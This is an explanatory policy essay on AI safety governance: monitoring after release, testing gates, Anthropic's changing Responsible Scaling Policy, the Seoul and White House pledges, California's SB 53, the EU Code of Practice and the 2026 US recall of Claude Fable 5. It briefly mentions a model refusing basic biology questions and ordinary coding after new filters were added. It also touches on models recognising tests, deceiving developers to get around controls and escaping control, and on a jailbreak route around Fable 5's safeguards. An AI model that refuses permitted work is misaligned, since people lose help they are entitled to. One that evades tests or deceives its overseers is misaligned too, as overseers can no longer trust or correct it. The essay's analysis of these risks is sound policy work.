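The opposite objection is that even a test on the day of release comes too early. Rao, Keller and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out the reasons in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, while real users ask things testers didn't think of, in workplaces testers have never seen. The same model can also answer the same question differently each time. Sycophancy (telling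 users what they want to hear), false claims and security exploits have all turned up after release.

The number of users matters too. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000. A tester who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers hold a million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Developers and their customers can check whether a system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects people on a large scale. A tester can make a fair start on security before release, but the large-scale effects don't exist until many people use the system.

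This is a strong argument for monitoring, but a weak one for abandoning measurement before release. Ten cases a day are a good way to learn about the harm in the example if it is a wrong answer about a train timetable, but if it is useful help with a pandemic weapon, even one case may be too many. Monitoring is also of little use to developers of open-weight models, who cannot see what people do with their copies.

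Monitoring, like testing, is still immature. Rao and colleagues found that best practices and even common terms were only beginning to form, and that organisations shared too little information about incidents. They list who should monitor, and how often, among the open questions. In December, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) added that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. Still, monitoring can prevent harm as well as record it, if an alert stops an agent before it finishes. This also works inside the company, so a developer can start monitoring before release.

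### More gates or regular reports

One reply is to keep the check at release and add earlier ones. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee supports this approach. It lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment as one gap in Britain's approach, and the lack of safety evidence before release as another.

Extra gates can catch more dangerous models, but the gain depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose a developer runs the better test from the earlier worked example, which catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, at three points instead of one. If the errors are independent, the share of dangerous models that get through falls from 30% to 2.7%, while the share of safe models that fail at least once rises from 10% to about 27%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a model that recognises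 one test will probably recognise the next. In the worst case, 30% of dangerous models still get through all three gates. Gates that rely on different evidence, such as a capability test at one point and a check of permissions at another, should do better than the same test three times.

The other reply is to replace single gates with regular reports on every model in use. A gate applies to a new model, but a developer can also raise the risk by giving an old model access to its training systems. To catch such changes, the research centre GovAI proposed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) that independent evaluators work inside the company, with access much like an employee's. They would continuously assess how the company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do and how well aligned its models are, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Chief executives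 of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting such assessments, and GovAI recommends starting now, with clear procedures for escalating any problems the evaluators find.

Risk reports on a fixed schedule would often miss the start of a model's internal use. Suppose reports are due every 91 days and developers introduce new models without regard to that schedule. If a model is used internally for 42 days before its announcement, as Mythos Preview was, there is a 46% chance that a report falls due in that time. For three weeks of internal use, the chance is 23%. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers instead write a report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, and that the report argue that the model is safe to use. Some developers already publish regular risk reports, and some laws now call for reports on internal use.

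Regular reports therefore suit risks that change with a company's practices, while gates suit risks that arrive with a new model. A standard can use both without repeating every test at each stage. It can require a first set of tests before wide internal use, a fuller set before release, and reports in between on what has changed. For open-weight models, the release gate remains the most important of these. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, using it inside the company may be as risky as selling it, and the people who decide on internal use are usually the ones who most want to use the model.

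## How standards differ from voluntary commitments

A developer can promise to run every test discussed so far and to hold a model back if the results are bad. By December 2025, twelve companies had published similar promises. Such a promise can have the same wording as a safety standard, but the two differ in who controls the rule once it becomes expensive to follow.

| | Voluntary commitment | Safety standard |
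|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | The developer | A regulator or another body that no single developer controls |
| Whom it covers | Developers that choose to adopt it | Every developer of a certain size, or of models with certain capabilities |
| Who checks | The developer, or someone it invites | Someone the developer can't dismiss |
| What a breach costs | Embarrassment, and perhaps staff and customers | A known penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a market |
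| Who can change it | The developer, whenever it likes | The body that wrote it |

The last row probably matters most, because a company that can change a rule never needs to break it. In a small example from October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and listed four places where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step, and others could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic openly published the list and judged that none of the shortfalls had posed more than a minimal risk, which was probably right. But having assessed its own breaches, it then relaxed the rules itself, doubling the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed safety margin.

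### Between a promise and a law

Most real arrangements mix the two columns. The purest voluntary commitment is a company's safety framework, its own published policy for managing severe risks.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a joint set of pledges, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main ones. The companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. No single company can rewrite the shared text, but each sets its own thresholds and so still decides how much it has promised.

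With an industry standard, a standards organisation writes the rule and an auditor can refuse or withdraw a certificate. A company without a certificate could lose business or insurance if its customers or insurers insist on one. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that such bodies could review developers' safety arguments until governments do. A company could still decline to take part.

A law can also require a company to follow its own framework. California's does, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that nobody is yet sure what would count as a violation. The company still writes the rule but no longer decides the penalty for breaking it. This gives it a reason to promise less, and in vaguer terms that are harder to break. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document to keep its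 safety policy focused on the risks it considers most important. This separation may also make the company's more ambitious promises harder to enforce.

### The case for starting with promises

Karnofsky argued for voluntary standards in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, written before any company had published a framework. He asked readers to imagine a "very hacky and imperfect" standard. Under it, if a model seemed able to copy itself and survive without help, the developer could not release it, or build a much bigger one, without strong assurances about its security and alignment. Several leading companies would sign up, some from conviction and others for good publicity. Companies that stayed out would then look odd and lose staff and customers, so more would join, as food companies had done with pledges on farm animals.

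Karnofsky thought this standard would help even though companies could game it, for instance by hiring a lenient auditor, or abandon it with no consequence beyond having to say so. Releasing a model without evidence of safety would risk bad press and unhappy employees, so companies would have more reason to make do with less capable models while they worked on alignment. Later, when governments decided to regulate, they would hire the people who had built the voluntary system and copy its rules. The rules would then become harder to evade, perhaps because government-authorised auditors could declare a system unsafe.

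Much of the first half came true. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed. The Seoul pledges drew on the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. There is also some evidence that publishing a document can change how people act inside a company. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after Anthropic published a report on its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, staff who wanted to loosen a filter were often reminded that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

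Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes another mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but Amodei is describing his own company's influence on its rivals.

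Governments have so far copied the form of the frameworks more than the substance. Karnofsky finds that a duty to have such a policy makes up a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He attributes this to legislators, who care enormously about what is feasible without slowing the industry and find it much easier to require what companies already do. This makes good voluntary practice more valuable, because it may become the legal minimum. It also limits the strategy, because legislators who wait for companies to go first are unlikely to require a pause that no company has tried.

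### What the companies have written

Two groups have compared the twelve frameworks and give quite different impressions of them. In December 2025 METR, which had introduced the idea of such policies two years earlier, counted how many contained each of nine elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when the company would halt a release, and eight say when it would halt development. Only seven cover elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, although a capability threshold is of little use without it.

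SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each company's policy from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which are based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The two results are compatible because METR recorded that a company intended to have some kind of oversight, while SaferAI looked for particular arrangements. For example, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

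The totals are low partly because SaferAI scores companies against criteria it calls aspirational. A more useful figure is 54%, the score a company would get by copying the best provision any company has already written for each criterion. That is three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. Immature science doesn't easily explain that gap, since a company can appoint a risk officer without better tests.

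SaferAI scored documents, so a company could do well by promising a lot and doing little, or badly by keeping good practices private. Its researchers also had to use judgement, and the group had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Still, its account of Elon Musk's xAI shows the risk of relying on a framework that the company can edit. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of computer security. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

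### Whether companies kept joint pledges

The easiest Seoul pledge to check is the promise to publish a framework. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, including all three Chinese companies. SaferAI names six of the eight, among them Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China. Publishing takes little effort and doesn't commit a company to a strict policy, so this is a poor record. It doesn't show whether companies have kept the pledge not to deploy dangerous models, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

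Starting in July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary pledges from 16 AI companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

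A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The pledge also fits some of the eleven badly, because they mostly don't develop models. High scores don't necessarily show that the pledge changed what companies did. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and might have done the same things without a pledge.

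The more damaging findings concern the White House's design of the scheme. It created no mechanism for monitoring the pledges, and much of the wording was too vague to show what would count as keeping them. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a signatory that never caught up with the leaders had promised almost nothing. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report what they have done, for example after six months. The pledges would still be voluntary, but outsiders could tell when a company had broken one.

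### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most detailed example of a company making a demanding promise and then withdrawing it. Anthropic used to present the policy as a public promise not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company would pause if a model reached the next level of capability before the safeguards were ready.

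*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI post by Williams and Freund, traces an exception to Anthropic's promises through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In principle, every promise in the policy now depended on what other companies did. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promises to be binding. Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite, accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

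On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

| | Before | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready in time | Pause, unless the exception applies | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards already in place against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Required at a higher level of capability | Recommended for the whole industry |
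| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements for the next two levels | A public roadmap of goals, which are not hard commitments |
| Account of overall risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research if the company has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. It also promises a delay if every rival with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. But if several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation most people worry about, Anthropic promises only to explain itself.

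Karnofsky thinks the next tier of security is out of reach and the threat of a pause is distorting. He also argues that a substantial voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. When he and METR developed them in 2023, they mainly wanted to give companies a reason to develop safeguards faster and governments something to copy. He rejects the idea that every company would pause if the others did, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity.

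The old thresholds came from asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could achieve it in time. Karnofsky now thinks a goal motivates people best if it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than for the world record. He also expects Risk Reports to be more honest, because a company that finds a high risk no longer has to halt its business.

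Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company could pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, or drop the promise and say why. They prefer the last option because it is honest. But they think a pause would have been expensive enough to convince people that the company was worried, and might have pushed governments to act. A report that admits to an unacceptable risk and justifies the release anyway won't have the same effect. They add that Anthropic could have made less demanding promises without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals on its roadmap. As things stand, they write, it will "effectively be grading its own homework".

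Critics complain that Anthropic kept the promise while it was easy to keep and dropped it when it was about to become hard. Karnofsky's timetable supports them, since he wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He replies that changing a principle early does less harm than changing it at the last moment, when other companies would conclude that anyone can scrap a safety promise once it becomes inconvenient. That is a fair reason for acting in February 2026 rather than later, but it does not answer the complaint, because a promise to stop is valuable only if it still holds when it is time to stop.

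Karnofsky also considers whether regulators will now dismiss companies' recommendations as empty talk. He says they might, or they might conclude that they can't leave safety to the companies. Although he helped invent the voluntary approach, he thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

### What happened next

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and on 2 December its website still listed the July text, version 3.4, as the newest. Some changes made the policy stricter. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's separate oversight body, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Other changes loosened the policy, such as one in July when Anthropic stopped promising to show the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees, citing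 the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

The new documents have some substance. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report sets out the company's case on misaligned models as eight claims, lists the limitations of that case, describes how the company monitors its own use of the models, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The target was to match everything that its bug bounty participants could find. This is the kind of ambitious but achievable goal that Karnofsky had in mind, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

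Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which the company reaches if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its stock market prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, according to the amendment as quoted in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

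Less than nine months had passed since version 3.0. The old policy had a very similar threshold, which seemed to require the security that Karnofsky thought was out of reach. Anthropic would probably have had to choose between pausing and invoking the exception. The current policy mainly requires Anthropic to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment and have an outsider review its Risk Reports.

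The critics were therefore right about the timing. But the episode also supports Karnofsky's point about honesty, since the company declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, and it would have had a strong reason to wait if the declaration had meant stopping work. The company made the declaration in a prospectus, and securities law punishes companies that mislead investors in one, so a binding rule may partly explain this candour.

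Anthropic then slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a release instead. It also quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. The company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

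Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, but it still paused for six weeks, a period it chose itself. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had triggered it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which is some reason to doubt that investors always punish caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. Karnofsky thought the old policy might require a much longer pause, possibly several years.

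The announcement came at the end of a bad month for Anthropic's reputation among people who worry about AI safety. According to Nolan, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. If this pressure contributed to the delay, Karnofsky was right in his playbook that embarrassment can change a company's behaviour. But nobody outside Anthropic can say how much pressure it would take next time, or whether it would work on a company that cares less about its reputation for safety.

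### Outside testing by invitation

Outside testers are also in a weak position under a voluntary scheme. Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. This is much more access than most outside testers have had, but they have it because Anthropic agreed to it.

Anthropic has tried to protect the independence of its Risk Report reviewers. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and its policy lets them publish anything except confidential information. METR's criticism of the February report suggests that invited reviewers can be blunt. However, the policy guarantees a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that passes the threshold for automated research and omits so much that the public can't judge the risk. A separate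 annual audit checks whether the company followed its own procedures but does not assess whether the results were safe.

More importantly, the company can change these terms. It could narrow the reviewers' access or not invite them back, and other developers don't have to invite anyone. A reviewer who wants to keep working inside AI companies has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if nobody threatens it. Amodei evidently doesn't think invitations are enough, since he wants legislation on frontier AI to include embedded evaluators. Evaluators with a legal right of access could publish unfavorable findings without worrying that the company would shut them out.

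## What laws and governments now require before release

By December 2026, California and the European Union had written legal duties for developers that wanted to release a frontier model. The US federal government had held up releases without publishing a rule for doing so. The three regimes are easiest to compare by what the developer must measure, what decision must follow, who checks, and what the penalty is for a breach.

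| | California (SB 53) | European Union (AI Act and Code of Practice) | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer measure? | Catastrophic risks, by methods it chooses | Systemic risks, including four that the Code names | Skill at cyberattacks, on a classified test, if the developer takes part |
| What decision must follow? | Whatever its own framework promises | Go ahead only if the risk meets criteria that the developer wrote | None on paper. In practice, officials forced two models off the market and narrowed the release of others |
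| Who checks? | The state, mostly from the developer's own documents | The European Commission's AI Office | The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department |
| What does a breach cost? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nothing on paper. In practice, possibly the right to sell the model |

None of the three has a published limit, the same for every developer, that decides whether a model may go on sale.

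### Disclosure laws in three American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 the state's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An expert report to the state then outlined the approach behind SB 53. As Singer and colleagues describe it in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, developers design the precautions because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims.

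The main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must do four things:

1. Publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, tests for them, reduces the risk, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights.
2. Publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outsiders played in them.
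3. Send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
4. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A risk is catastrophic under the act if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

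The act doesn't set a common limit on risk. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives a novice more than a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen, and another sets its limit at 20%. Both then release models that give a novice a 10% chance. Only the first company has broken the law, although both models pose the same danger to the public. The state can fine that company, but the act doesn't give the state power to stop either release.

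SB 53 comes close to enacting Karnofsky's minimal demand. A large developer can't easily deploy a dangerous model unknowingly, because it has to assess the model and publish a summary of the assessment. The act also punishes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a developer may still deploy a model it knows is dangerous. The maximum fine for one violation amounts to no more than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so a public lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

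Verification is the weaker half of the scheme. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in the act are events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it met those conditions for deception. Singer and colleagues say California still needs better reporting of serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models.

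New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's law is still stricter in some ways, since developers have 72 hours to report an incident and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. Illinois has passed a law with the same main elements, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

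AEI, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That pace is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to deny a regulator the power to stop a release, because a regulator can update its tests without a new law. The lack of such a power is a political choice, since legislators in California and New York voted to ban unreasonably risky releases and the governor of each state kept the ban out of the law.

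### Europe's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. These developers must evaluate the model, including by having people attack it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

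The Code's procedure resembles the one that Koessler and colleagues proposed for choosing thresholds:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It defines acceptance criteria, normally as tiers of capability, and explains why a risk that meets them is acceptable.
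3. It tests the model and estimates each risk, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.
5. It sends the AI Office a report on all this by the time it places the model on the market.

The fourth step is a decision rule, which California's law lacks. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to test most new models, unless the developer can show that a model is similar to one known to be safe or can't find a qualified evaluator. But the developer writes the criteria in the second step, so it still largely decides how much risk the public should bear.

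The fifth step also allows a developer acting in good faith to deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version immediately. The developer doesn't have to wait for a response either, so it can start selling the model before anyone at the AI Office has read the argument for its safety.

The Commission's powers apply mainly after release. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model directly or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, which is enough to affect its decisions, unlike California's $1 million.

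The power to recall a model can achieve much of what a licence would if the model runs on the developer's own servers. It achieves very little for open weights, because the Commission can order a company to stop distributing a file but can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Europe's rules would be much stronger if the AI Office had to review the report on an open-weight model before the developer published the weights.

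### The executive order of June 2026

The federal government has no comparable statute. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, began a voluntary scheme. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

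The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials and developers would choose those partners together. The government's access period may end well before a public release.

The order addresses only hacking risk, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in the order from making AI systems safe to protecting against outside threats. It adds that the scheme could miss risks if a major developer declines to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

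One sentence in the order, which later became important, states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing because it does not affect any powers officials have under other laws, which a later section expressly preserves.

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the scheme voluntary in form but noted that it created a substantial structure for reviewing models before release. Heath (2026) was more critical in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, arguing that the order bypassed ordinary rulemaking and relied on broad executive discretion, which the government used four days after the article appeared.

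### Nineteen days off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. In the weeks before, the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Then researchers at Amazon got the model to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

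On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department requiring it to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

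The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers.

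This is an argument from marginal risk, made by a company that was losing sales, and the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence against it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the danger was serious, but they can see that the procedure failed one of the conditions for an informed decision, because nobody had settled beforehand how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary for this reason. It also criticised the timing, since withdrawing a model after release disrupts customers who already rely on it.

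Some critics suspected that the export control was revenge for an earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to supply a version of its model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control, and that the government reportedly had no plans to impose one on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

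The government let a limited group use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. After a review, it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to customers the next day. Anthropic had added filters that sent some computer security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that Fable 5 also refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding.

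In one respect this worked as a safety standard should. Someone found a weakness, the developer addressed it, and the model went back on sale. But the next developer could not look up which weaknesses would lead to a recall or what would end one.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The request makes it less likely that the action against Anthropic was only political, since OpenAI had no similar quarrel with the Pentagon. But the request only briefly delayed OpenAI's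 release, whereas the order to Anthropic led to a recall.

OpenAI's own threshold would have allowed the release. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for attacking them, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. OpenAI cited its remaining uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases. It also argued that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because such control kept the best tools from users and defenders.

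The limited preview began on 26 June. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration then told OpenAI it could go ahead, and the public launch followed on 9 July.

A White House official disputed this account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the June order as barring mandatory licensing. But the relevant section of the order states only that it does not itself authorise licensing, and the government had used export controls against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. A company asked on 25 June to delay a release therefore had good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business.

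In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme for the government and companies to find and fix software flaws. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) relayed a CNBC report in which people familiar with the programme said developers would need explicit government approval for the partners that got early access to new models. A White House official again replied that everything was voluntary, but that position also fits poorly with the reported approval requirement.

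### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

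It is reasonable to keep part of such a scheme secret, because developers could train their models on a published test and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. These risks justify hiding the test questions, but not hiding which models are covered, how long a review lasts or how a developer can appeal.

Secrecy also favours the companies that officials choose to brief. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had seen the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish it. A small developer can't prepare for a rule it hasn't read, and it may not learn that the rule applies until an official contacts it.

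### Licensing without a licensing law

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued when Trump signed the order that it would create involuntary licensing in practice. On 26 June, with Fable 5 withdrawn and GPT-5.6 restricted, he wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved him right. Although the foundation is on the political right, the essay's criticism closely matches that of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, on the left.

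Ball, who later joined OpenAI, would have the government regulate AI companies instead of individual models, according to a summary by SmarterX. Government-certified auditors would check whether each company follows its own published safety framework. This would replace phone calls from officials with a predictable procedure and give outside checkers some independence. But it has the same main weakness as SB 53, because a company could still pass its audit by promising little.

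The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It worries that an administration could abuse secret rules, for example by giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party. Despite its complaints about June, Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

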